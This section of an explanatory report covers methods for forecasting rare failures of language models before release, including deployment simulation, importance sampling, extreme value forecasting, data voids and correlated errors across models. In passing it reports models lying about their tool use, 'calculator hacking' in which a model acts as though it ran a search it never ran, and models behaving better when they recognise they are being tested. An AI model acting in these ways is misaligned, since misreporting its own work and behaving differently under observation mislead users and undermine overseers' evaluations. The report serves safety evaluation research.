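The most ambitious public attempt to estimate failure rates from realistic queries is deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model answers messages from past users' conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, choose a user's message at random and delete everything after it. The new model then writes the next answer. Another model checks the answers for 20 categories of misbehavior, and the share it flags in each category is the forecast. If OpenAI releases the new model, the researchers grade its real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

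The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, spread over four releases in the GPT-5 series, so no single model was tested on that many. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 after its release, and the researchers used them to check their forecasts for that model. They finalized those forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. They made the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect.

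Eleven of the 20 categories cover harmful content and the treatment of vulnerable users, such as hate, self-harm and the reinforcement of delusions. The other nine cover signs of dishonesty and similar problems, such as lying about tool use. No category directly covers data voids. The "fabricated facts" category applies when a model's own reasoning indicates that a statement is untrue, so it would not cover a chatbot that repeated a seller's claims about a fake supplement without recognizing that they were false.

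The simulation was good at predicting whether a problem would get better or worse. Across three releases, the rate of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%). OpenAI's existing test, which uses real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, got seven right. When Williams and colleagues included dishonesty and the other categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes. For harmful content alone, with small changes included, it got 20 of 27 right, compared with 16 for the existing test.

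Three of the existing test's six mistakes on large changes concerned extremism, and they show how a clean test can mislead. None of the four models gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change from one model to the next. In real use, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6.

Predicting the exact rate was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, and some errors were much larger. At that median, a forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

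| Flagged answers per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. This was about 21 times as common as forecast, which over a billion answers means 352,000 cases instead of 17,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated system and the real one. They calculate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering might fix much of the problem.

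Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would have the same failure rates as GPT-5.2. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would have supported the method). Many rates had barely changed, which favored the simple forecast. Of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer in eight. OpenAI would have had warning from the simulation that lying about tools was about to triple, which the old rate couldn't have shown. This advantage matters because developers most need a warning when a rate is about to change, but 11 categories are too few to establish how large the advantage is.

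The simulation more clearly solved another problem, which is that models can often tell when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled 5.1% of the simulated ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of traditional tests.

Even so, the sample leaves out some relevant conversations. It excludes temporary chats, which people may prefer for embarrassing questions, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data. Because the conversations are old, it also can't include questions about a name or phrase that first appears after the release. Data voids are also hard to replay because the pages a search returns can change after the original conversation. In a separate experiment with coding agents, the researchers made tool use more realistic by having another model imitate the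 tools' responses, but they didn't test this on web searches in data voids.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private data, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models.

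Forecasts from the public data were less accurate but still informative. Williams and colleagues report that forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right about half the time. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to tool use and longer tasks as in the others. WildChat conversations are mostly short, and 3% of those in the sample are only a greeting.

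Grading without access to a model's private reasoning, as an outside auditor would have to do, made the forecasts only somewhat worse on average. But it made errors about three times as large for concealed uncertainty, a category especially relevant to data voids.

### How rare a failure the simulation can detect

In a test of 100,000 conversations, a single failure is a rate of one in 100,000. Sheahan and Carroll note that the true rate would have to be about three times as high for the test to have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure, which is the rule of three in reverse. OpenAI's larger private samples can detect rarer failures, but the company still doesn't expect to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure just below that limit would happen nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages.

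The threshold for discovering a new kind of misbehavior is higher. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4. For them to be confident that a new kind would appear that often, while allowing for up to ten such kinds, its true rate had to be about one in 35,000. That is nearly seven times the rule-of-three bound for a sample of that size. The audit found no new kinds. It would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that behavior was fairly common, so this is little evidence that the audit can find rare ones.

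Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. The chance of seeing it would be under 10%, yet a billion conversations would contain about 100 cases. They suggest that future versions could use stratified sampling to concentrate on conversations more likely to go wrong, and other researchers have tried importance sampling and extreme value methods for the same purpose. None of these methods would help if a new model's abilities created dangers that the old conversations never triggered.

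## Forecasting failures beyond the size of the test

A developer can sometimes estimate a failure rate too low to show up in an ordinary test. For rare outputs, testers usually use importance sampling. They pick one query, sample answers from a source where the failure is common, then reweight those answers to recover the failure's true probability. For rare queries, they can use extreme value forecasting. They measure how risky each query in a sample is, then use the riskiest ones to predict how risky the worst query in a much larger sample would be.

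### Importance sampling for a single query

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a particular query once in 100,000 times. A tester who simply repeated the query would need around 10 million answers, about 100 of them dangerous, to estimate that rate to within about 10%. The tester could instead sample from a substitute model that gives dangerous answers often, such as a version of the chatbot with weakened safety training. The substitute fails far more often than the chatbot, but the tester can correct for this because a language model assigns a probability to every answer it could write.

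Let *r*(*x*) be the probability that the real model writes answer *x*, and *s*(*x*) the probability that the substitute does. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the answer is dangerous and 0 if it is not. After sampling *k* answers from the substitute, the tester estimates the real failure rate as

(1/*k*) × the sum of *h*(*x*) × *r*(*x*)/*s*(*x*) over the *k* answers.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions. The substitute writes answer *x* with probability *s*(*x*), and a dangerous *x* then counts for *r*(*x*)/*s*(*x*). Their product is *r*(*x*), so each dangerous answer contributes its probability in the real model. This works only if the substitute has some chance of writing every dangerous answer that the real model could write.

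An unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong in any single test. In the invented example below, only two answers, A and B, are dangerous, and together they make up the real failure rate of one in 100,000. The weight is *r*(*x*)/*s*(*x*).

| | Real model | Balanced substitute | Weight | Lopsided substitute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 in a million | 10% | 0.00002 | 50% | 0.000004 |
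| Answer B | 8 in a million | 40% | 0.00002 | 0.01% | 0.08 |

With the balanced substitute, 100 samples include about 50 dangerous answers, and the estimate is usually within about 10% of the truth. The lopsided substitute also produces about 50 dangerous answers, but in 99 tests out of 100 all of them are A, and the estimate is two in a million, a fifth of the true rate. In the remaining test, B appears and the estimate is about 800 in a million, 80 times the true rate. The average over many tests is correct, but a developer who runs one test will probably get the low figure. They couldn't tell from the results that it was too low, because every dangerous answer they saw had the same weight.

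Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error. If a share *f* of the substitute's answers are dangerous, the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true rate, is

(1/*k*) × [(1 − *f*)/*f* + *D*/*f*].

*D* measures how unevenly the substitute raises the probabilities of the different dangerous answers. It is zero for the balanced substitute and about 3,200 for the lopsided one, which would need 640,000 samples to match the precision the balanced one reaches with 100. The variance becomes very large when the substitute rarely writes a dangerous answer that the real model is relatively likely to write.

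Long answers make this harder to avoid. A model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the answer's weight is the product of a ratio for each token. If each ratio were 5% too high, the weight of a 200-token answer would be about 17,000 times what it should be.

### Harmful answers from models that usually refuse

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to harmful answers. They first showed how much a single answer can miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the safety training. For the first column below, they took one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next token. For the second, they drew 10,000 random answers per request.

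| Model | Requests that got a harmful answer in one try | Requests that got at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests with a harmful answer rose from 5 to about 232. The 74.0% is the share of requests with at least one harmful answer, not the share of answers that were harmful. A request counts the same whether one or 5,000 of its 10,000 answers were harmful. The comparison shows that a request can look safe in an ordinary test and still fail often enough to matter at scale. Two models that score the same with one answer per request can also differ when testers repeat the requests.

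Some of the increase could come from errors by the language model that graded the answers. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000. The actual false-alarm rate was probably lower, since one in 50,000 would be enough to explain all of Olmo's 17.9%. If the grader was equally accurate on Llama's answers, false alarms can't explain most of the 74.0%. But the five models may refuse in different ways, and some kinds of refusal may be easier to misjudge.

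Angell and colleagues built a substitute by changing a model's internal activations so that it refused less often. They mixed the altered model with the original to keep the weights stable, and searched for the mixture that seemed likely to give the most precise estimates. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a failure rate of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary answers would have only a 5% chance of containing a failure.

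The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per query. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers would appear about once in such a check, so the check is rough at that rate and nearly useless for rarer failures. One of their estimates was five in a trillion, which nobody could confirm by ordinary sampling.

They also tried the method on ordinary but leading questions. One of these, about the mating habits of the nonexistent "Pacific Tree Octopus", resembles a data void. In one answer, Llama-3.1-8B reported finding no reliable information, but in another it gave the animal a scientific name and a habitat. Across 20 such questions and 20 that invited flattery or agreement, importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling for two models, and its advantage was larger when the failures were rarer.

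Outsiders can't easily use this version of the method on a commercial chatbot, because it requires access to the model's weights. Angell and colleagues also tested only single questions and models that answer without a separate reasoning step. A chatbot that searches the web is harder to forecast, because its failure rate depends on which pages it reads.

### Rates below one in 10,000

Researchers had tried importance sampling on much rarer events, though in a simpler setting. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the research group ARC tried to predict how often tiny language models would output a chosen token. The models always gave their most likely next token, so the input alone determined whether the chosen token appeared, and the rarity came from the input, as it does with rare queries. The true rates ranged from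 one in a billion to one in 100,000, and each method could run a model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling did better than methods that extrapolated from the models' internal activations. ARC remained interested in the extrapolation methods because importance sampling doesn't help when a tester can't find any input that causes the failure.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies techniques from statistical physics to whole passages of text. The researchers asked how often a small model trained on children's stories would write something very hard to read. Their program repeatedly cut a story at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result in a way that favored harder text. They repeated this with different strengths of bias, then reweighted the results to reconstruct the original model's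 probabilities. According to the paper's conference page, the method reached properties with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion from only 8 million generated texts.

Many of the stories with extreme scores repeated the same syllable dozens of times, which the readability formula treats as a very long word. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the most extreme estimates by nearly their full size, so Dorman and colleagues trust them only to the right order of magnitude. Readability changes gradually as the program edits a story, which helps the program move toward the extreme cases, but a dangerous answer may be completely unlike the harmless ones around it. When Yang and colleagues ran this method on events with known probabilities, it found no examples of any event rarer than about one in 100,000.

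Yang and colleagues' own method trains the substitute to produce the event while penalizing it for drifting too far from the original model. They tested it on 319 harmless events, mostly the appearance of a particular token, because they could accurately calculate those probabilities another way. For the smaller of their two models and events between one in a billion and one in 10 million, 128 samples per estimate were enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. Training each substitute took another 38,400 samples, but the method still needed hundreds of times fewer samples in total than ordinary sampling. That reduction fell to at most 35-fold when an event required three different tokens in a fixed order, and at most 11-fold when they could appear in any order. A dangerous answer can take many more forms than that, so the single-token results probably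 overstate how well the method would work for dangerous answers.

Another approach needs less compute and uses a trend line instead of the weights. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blended a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with a version that no longer tended to refuse. They measured how often each blend complied with harmful requests and extended the trend to the original model. Suppose the failure rate is 10% when the original makes up 50% of the blend, 1% at 60% and 0.1% at 70%. If the rate keeps falling tenfold with every 10 percentage points, it will be one in a million for the original model.

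This method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling, but for a different task from the one Angell and colleagues studied. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that had produced no failures in 100 answers and measured how well each method separated those that would fail at least once in 100,000 answers from those that would not. A method can separate requests well and still get their exact failure rates wrong. Their method also beat importance sampling, but that comparison used the version that no longer refused as the substitute and omitted the tuning that Angell and colleagues used to keep the weights stable.

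All these substitutes produce failures on purpose. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe. Reading a harmful answer in a laboratory is fairly safe, but letting a less safe agent delete real files is not.

### Extreme value forecasting across queries

A perfect estimate for one query tells us nothing about the queries that the tester didn't think of. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method based on each query's elicitation probability, *p*, the chance that a single answer to the query shows a specified bad behavior. Two queries that both got a harmless answer in a test may have very different values of *p*, and this difference provides information about queries outside the test.

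The tester first estimates *p* for every query in a sample and converts it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), where ln is the natural logarithm. The score rises with *p*, from about −2.2 when *p* is 0.0001 to −1.9 at 0.001 and 0.4 at 0.5. The tester then takes the ten highest scores and plots each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. In a sample of 1,000 queries, these shares run from one in 1,000 to ten in 1,000. A straight line fitted to the ten points gives the forecast.

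The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value follows one of three families of distributions. For one of them, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share of values above some level falls in a nearly straight line as that level rises. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this family, but whether a particular set of scores fits it has to be tested.

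If *S* is the share of queries with a score above ψ, the fitted line is ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, where *a* is negative. Let *Q* be the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. At that score *S* is 1/*n*, so

−ln *n* = *aQ* + *b*, and therefore *Q* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.

The tester converts the score back into a probability with *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*)). The paper's formula for *Q* has a minus sign in front of *b* that doesn't follow from the line before the formula.

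Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, the top one in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and the top one in 1,000 has 0.001. The line through these points has *a* = −8.0 and *b* = −22.4. On this line, −ln *p* shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | test |
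| 1,000 | 0.001 | test |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | forecast |
| 1 million | 0.05 | forecast |
| 1 billion | 0.29 | forecast |

With the printed sign, the figure for 100,000 queries would be about 0.99 instead of 0.02.

The forecast of 0.29 means that the riskiest of a billion queries would produce the bad behavior 29% of the time, not that 29% of users would see a failure. The same line can predict how many queries exceed a given level of risk. In this example, about one query in 6.6 million, or roughly 150 in a billion, would fail at least a tenth of the time.

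Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every query once. That chance can be high even if no query is especially risky, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests concerned requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 subjects. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 and compared them with measurements from larger samples. For the riskiest query, they used four Claude models and larger samples of 10,000 to 90,000. They also tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table converts their average errors into factors, so 10 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

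| Forecast | Error with the top ten scores | Error with the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 20 | 320 |

Forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. That is useful if a developer only needs to know whether a risk is closer to one in a million or one in a thousand. But if the average error, a factor of 50, is for the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary of the research, reports a better result for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, with 86% within a factor of ten.

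The method underestimated the risk of the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more worrying before a release because they give developers false confidence, but frequent overestimates could delay a model that is safe enough. In a separate experiment on choosing which model to use for generating test queries, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

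Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would write one exact sentence, because calculating that takes little computation. Such probabilities can be extremely small, which helps explain the large errors. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that suggested useful information. The average error for the riskiest query was only a factor of about 1.5, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether that query would fail more than half the time. Angell and colleagues suggest measuring the elicitation probabilities with importance sampling, which would reduce the computation needed for realistic tests like this one.

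None of these experiments extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, such as from 100 queries to 100,000. Jones and colleagues think that reaching billions would take only slightly more extrapolation on the graph. That seems too confident, because a small error in the line's slope causes a larger forecast error the further the line is extended. If the top one in 1,000 in the example had an elicitation probability of 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 0.02 to 0.06, and the one for a billion from 0.29 to 0.56. Chance variation in the sample could easily produce a difference like that. The line could also bend beyond the test, and ten points from a sample of 1,000 wouldn't reveal it. The forecast for a billion queries is therefore closer to a guess than the one for 100,000, which is within the range that the experiments covered.

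### When future queries differ from the test

Both methods require the tester to know what people will ask. Importance sampling gives a failure rate for a query the tester has chosen. Extreme value forecasting covers queries nobody has tested, but only if they come from the same source as the sample. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and say they didn't study what happens when it fails. They hope past queries will be representative for many kinds of risk, but note that adversaries may adapt to a new model and that people may start using it for new things.

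Estimates of rare failures can depend heavily on the source of the test queries. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often 12 models would write extremely long answers and how often ten of them would get stuck repeating themselves. Their method needs only a model's answers, so it works on commercial models. It generates artificial queries from another language model's vocabulary and moves step by step toward queries that cause worse behavior. The estimated probabilities varied substantially with the model that supplied the vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often real users would see the behavior.

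Rewording a request can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request about spreading prejudice, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such differences, but ordinary sampling confirmed the general pattern. Among 100 of the requests, 11% of the originals produced a harmful answer from that model within 100 tries, compared with 61% of the riskiest rewordings.

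Forecasting can still work despite this sensitivity if the sample contains the same mixture of wordings that users will type, because the risky ones are then part of the pattern that the forecast extends. Angell and colleagues put 30% of their 7,725 reworded queries in a test set and used it to predict the risk of the rest fairly accurately. But they divided the queries at random, so almost every request had rewordings in both groups. The experiment therefore shows that a forecast can cover new wordings of familiar requests, but not what would happen with subjects missing from the test set.

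Data voids break the assumption more seriously, because news events and manipulators create them after the test. Even a very large sample of queries from the month before the Sutherland Springs church shooting would have contained hardly any searches for the town or the gunman. The rule of three fails here for the same reason.

A void can also change the risk of a query already in the test. If a parent asked about the imaginary supplement Ulvexa before its seller had published anything, the chatbot might correctly say that it found nothing. After the seller published, the same question could produce a false assurance of safety. ChatGPT's answers often changed in this way once Guerra and colleagues had published their false pages. A developer who had measured the elicitation probabilities before publication would have recorded values near zero. More sampling would not have helped, because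 the pages that caused the failures didn't exist yet.

Manipulators add a further problem because they don't choose queries at random. In the worked example, the riskiest of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.02. If a manipulator finds that query and uses a search directive to persuade a million people to ask it, the expected number of failures is 20,000, even though the model hasn't changed.

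Some data voids fit the assumption better than others. Outdated terms and long-standing loaded questions tend to persist for years, so a large sample of past queries can include them. Such a sample is most likely to miss breaking news and strategic new terms.

For these types, a developer could forecast how the model behaves in a void separately from how many voids will open and how many people will reach them. To forecast the model's behavior, the developer could create a few hundred artificial voids, as Guerra and colleagues did on a smaller scale, measure the elicitation probability in each and fit the line to the ten worst. Records of past news events and campaigns give some guidance on how many voids will open and how many people will reach them, but manipulators can change their behavior when they learn what a new model gets wrong.

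Developers can also test the assumption by fitting a forecast to one month's queries and checking it against later months, much as OpenAI compared its deployment simulation with real traffic. Jones and colleagues suggest that, after a release, developers track the highest elicitation probability as new queries arrive and update the forecast. That would catch slow changes, such as a phrase that gains users over several weeks. It would help less with a breaking-news void, where many people may have asked their question before the first update.

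## Whether more users make each rare failure matter more

Even a developer who could forecast every failure rate accurately would have to decide how much rare failures should count. If the number of users doubles, the harmful answers double and so do the useful ones, so the ratio between them stays the same. This is an argument against counting rare failures more just because a billion people use the product.

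### Two models at two scales

Suppose data voids make up 0.5% of queries. Model A answers 95% of ordinary queries acceptably and gives a harmful answer in 2% of voids. Model B answers 94% of ordinary queries acceptably and gives a harmful answer in 0.2% of voids. If all other answers in voids count as acceptable, A's average score is 95.0% and B's is 94.0%.

Of a billion queries, 995 million are ordinary and 5 million are voids. A makes 9.95 million fewer ordinary errors than B, but it gives 100,000 harmful answers while B gives 10,000.

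| | Per million queries | Per billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors that A avoids | 9,950 | 9.95 million |
| Harmful answers that A adds | 90 | 90,000 |
| Ordinary errors avoided per harmful answer added | about 111 | about 111 |

B is therefore the better model only if a harmful answer is at least about 111 times as bad as an ordinary error. If *s* is the severity of a harmful answer and *N* the number of queries, B does less harm when

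*s* × *N* × 0.005 × (0.02 − 0.002) > *N* × 0.995 × (0.06 − 0.05).

*N* appears on both sides and cancels out, but the threshold still depends on the share of voids. If voids made up 1% of queries, the threshold would fall to 55, and at 0.25% it would rise to about 222. For this decision, a developer needs a good estimate of the share of voids much more than a count of users.

Whether harmful answers are 111 times as bad as ordinary errors depends on what they do. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), compares safety measures using a monetary value for preventing a death. That value was about £1.65 million in 2008, according to HSE's since-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. Suppose an ordinary error wastes one minute, worth 20p. A death is then as bad as about 8 million ordinary errors. If one harmful answer in 10,000 led to a death, the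 average harmful answer would be at least 825 times as bad as an ordinary error, and B would clearly be better. If only one in 100,000 did, the deaths alone would make the average harmful answer about 83 times as bad, and the choice would depend on injuries and financial losses.

An average-case metric counts a harmful answer as one more error, so A scores better no matter how severe the harm is. Ignoring severity is as much a mistake for a product with a thousand users as for one with a billion.

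People do react to totals, however. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, describes a hypothetical car with a one-in-100,000 chance per year of causing a death through a technical fault. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, it can expect 0.01 deaths a year, and nobody notices. If it sells 10 million, it can expect 100 deaths a year, which the public may find unacceptable even though no individual driver runs a greater risk. But 10,000 times as many people also get to use the car. Anyone who would ban it at 10 million sales but not at 1,000 needs a reason other than the deaths being more visible.

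The number of users matters in its own right only if harms and benefits don't grow in proportion to each other. A larger audience might raise the failure rate, make each failure more severe or make prevention cheaper per user.

### When everyone gets the same mistake

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many people or institutions rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. The main danger is that they all fail together.

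Suppose a million people ask the same question, and any given chatbot has a 1% chance of misunderstanding it and misleading everyone who asks. If they all use one chatbot, there is a 1% chance that a million people are misled. If they are spread evenly over ten independent chatbots, there is about a 10% chance that at least one fails, but that would usually mislead only 100,000 people. The expected number of people misled is 10,000 in both cases, so relying on one chatbot adds to expected harm only if misleading a million people at once is more than ten times as bad as misleading 100,000.

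Monoculture can also raise the average harm by making second opinions less useful. If two chatbots each give a false answer to 2% of void questions, and their errors are independent, someone who believes an answer only when both agree will be misled on at most 0.04% of those questions. If the chatbots make exactly the same errors, that person will be misled on 2%, as often as if they had asked only one chatbot.

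Different companies' models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their designs and makers differed, so a second opinion from another model may not become more independent as AI improves.

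Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20%. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of the gap is error, but applying to more firms helped them much less than it would have if the models had disagreed more.

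Theorists see benefits as well as harms in monoculture. According to the summary in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off. Peng and Garg found that monoculture can help applicants identify suitable matches, though it makes outcomes more variable for those at high risk.

It is also hard to say how much of the agreement is surprising. If half the questions on a test are so easy that every model gets them right, and the other half so hard that every model gets them wrong, each model is 50% accurate. A simple calculation from those accuracies predicts that two independent models will both be right or both be wrong on half the questions, but they match on all of them, though neither has influenced the other. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan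 (2026) reanalyzed the data Kim and colleagues used and allowed for each question's difficulty. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

That doesn't settle the question, because researchers have to infer difficulty from which questions the models get wrong. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, the excess agreement fell to the level of noise, since any question those models all got wrong looked hard. The excess reappeared when the researchers added models from other companies. They couldn't tell whether the full set of models was diverse or so uniform that their method couldn't detect the uniformity.

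*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) has a similar problem. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, but it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors.

A second opinion may not help in a data void. If the only page about a supplement is false, two chatbots that read it may both repeat it. It makes no difference to the user whether the chatbots agree because of monoculture or because the question is hard, but the remedy depends on the cause. A wider choice of models would help if the models were too alike, but not if they all had to rely on the same bad page.

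This argument is more about how many different models people use than how many people use them. If everyone relies on one model, a second opinion is no worse with a billion users than with a thousand. Relying on one model also has an advantage, because the company can correct a mistake for everyone at once.

### A bigger prize for manipulators

Attackers can also exploit shared errors. When programmers ask for code, chatbots sometimes recommend software that doesn't exist, and an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined such inventions in the programming language Rust and found that 55% of the errors involving modules (named units of code) appeared in more than one model, compared with 25% of the other errors. One malicious upload could therefore harm users of several chatbots.

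An attack of this kind costs about the same whether ten people encounter it or ten million. A manipulator who thinks only of money will fill a data void if

people who ask × chance that the chatbot repeats the claim × gain per person misled

is greater than the cost. Guerra and colleagues spent $1,080 on their entire experiment, or about $19 for each of their 56 pages, presumably without counting their own labor. Elaborate writing hardly seemed to matter. Pages with statistics, citations and other features meant to attract chatbots did no better than pages without them, although the experiment could have missed a small effect. A manipulator's main expense is getting onto a site that search engines notice.

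Suppose a manipulator spends $20 on a page, the chatbot repeats it in 30% of answers, and each misled person is worth $1 to the manipulator. The manipulator recovers the $20 once 67 people have asked. If one user in 100,000 asks, the page would earn about $3 from a chatbot with a million users, which wouldn't cover its cost, and about $3,000 from a chatbot with a billion.

The scale-invariance argument fails here because the failure rate rises with the number of users. If manipulators created enough new voids to raise the voids' share of queries from 0.5% to 1.5%, model B would be better whenever a harmful answer was at least 37 times as bad as an ordinary error, down from 111 times.

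The effect is probably weaker than the example suggests. Many chatbots search the same web, so a manipulator can reach the users of all of them. A small chatbot may return false pages that someone wrote for the users of a large one, so keeping a product small may do little to protect its users. Large companies can also spend more on detecting manipulation, which makes an attack harder.

Some manipulators don't need a large audience. In the Oregon fraud case, the alleged victims lost about $50,000 each on average. When one victim can lose that much, a single reader is enough to justify creating a page, and a billion more users who never search for the man's name don't add to the incentive. The argument from incentives applies mainly to mass propaganda and scams that take little from each victim.

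### Repairs with a fixed price

Once a developer knows how to fix a failure, the fix costs roughly the same for a thousand users as for a billion, but its benefit grows with every user. British safety law has a test for weighing such costs and benefits, which requires the operator of a dangerous plant to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the operator must adopt a reasonable safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. In HSE's guidance, the highest acceptable ratio of cost to benefit is never below 1 where the test applies, and it increases with the level of risk. One suggested ceiling is 10.

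Suppose a repair costs £3 million and would prevent two deaths a year for every billion users. For a product with a billion users, one year's benefit is £3.3 million at the 2008 value. The cost is 0.9 times the benefit, so the company should make the repair. For a product with 10 million users, the benefit is £33,000 and the cost is 91 times as large, so the smaller company could reasonably decline.

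This is a good argument for holding large companies to a higher standard. It justifies looking for failures so rare that a small company would be right to ignore them. But it doesn't justify giving harmful answers more weight relative to ordinary errors, because fixing an ordinary error is also more worthwhile with a billion users. If a company can make only one of two fixes, the number of users doesn't change which one is better.

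The argument also doesn't apply to every kind of prevention. Having another model check each answer costs money on every query, so the total cost grows with use. Choosing model B over model A adds one ordinary error for every hundred ordinary queries, however many queries there are.

### Proving that a rate is low enough

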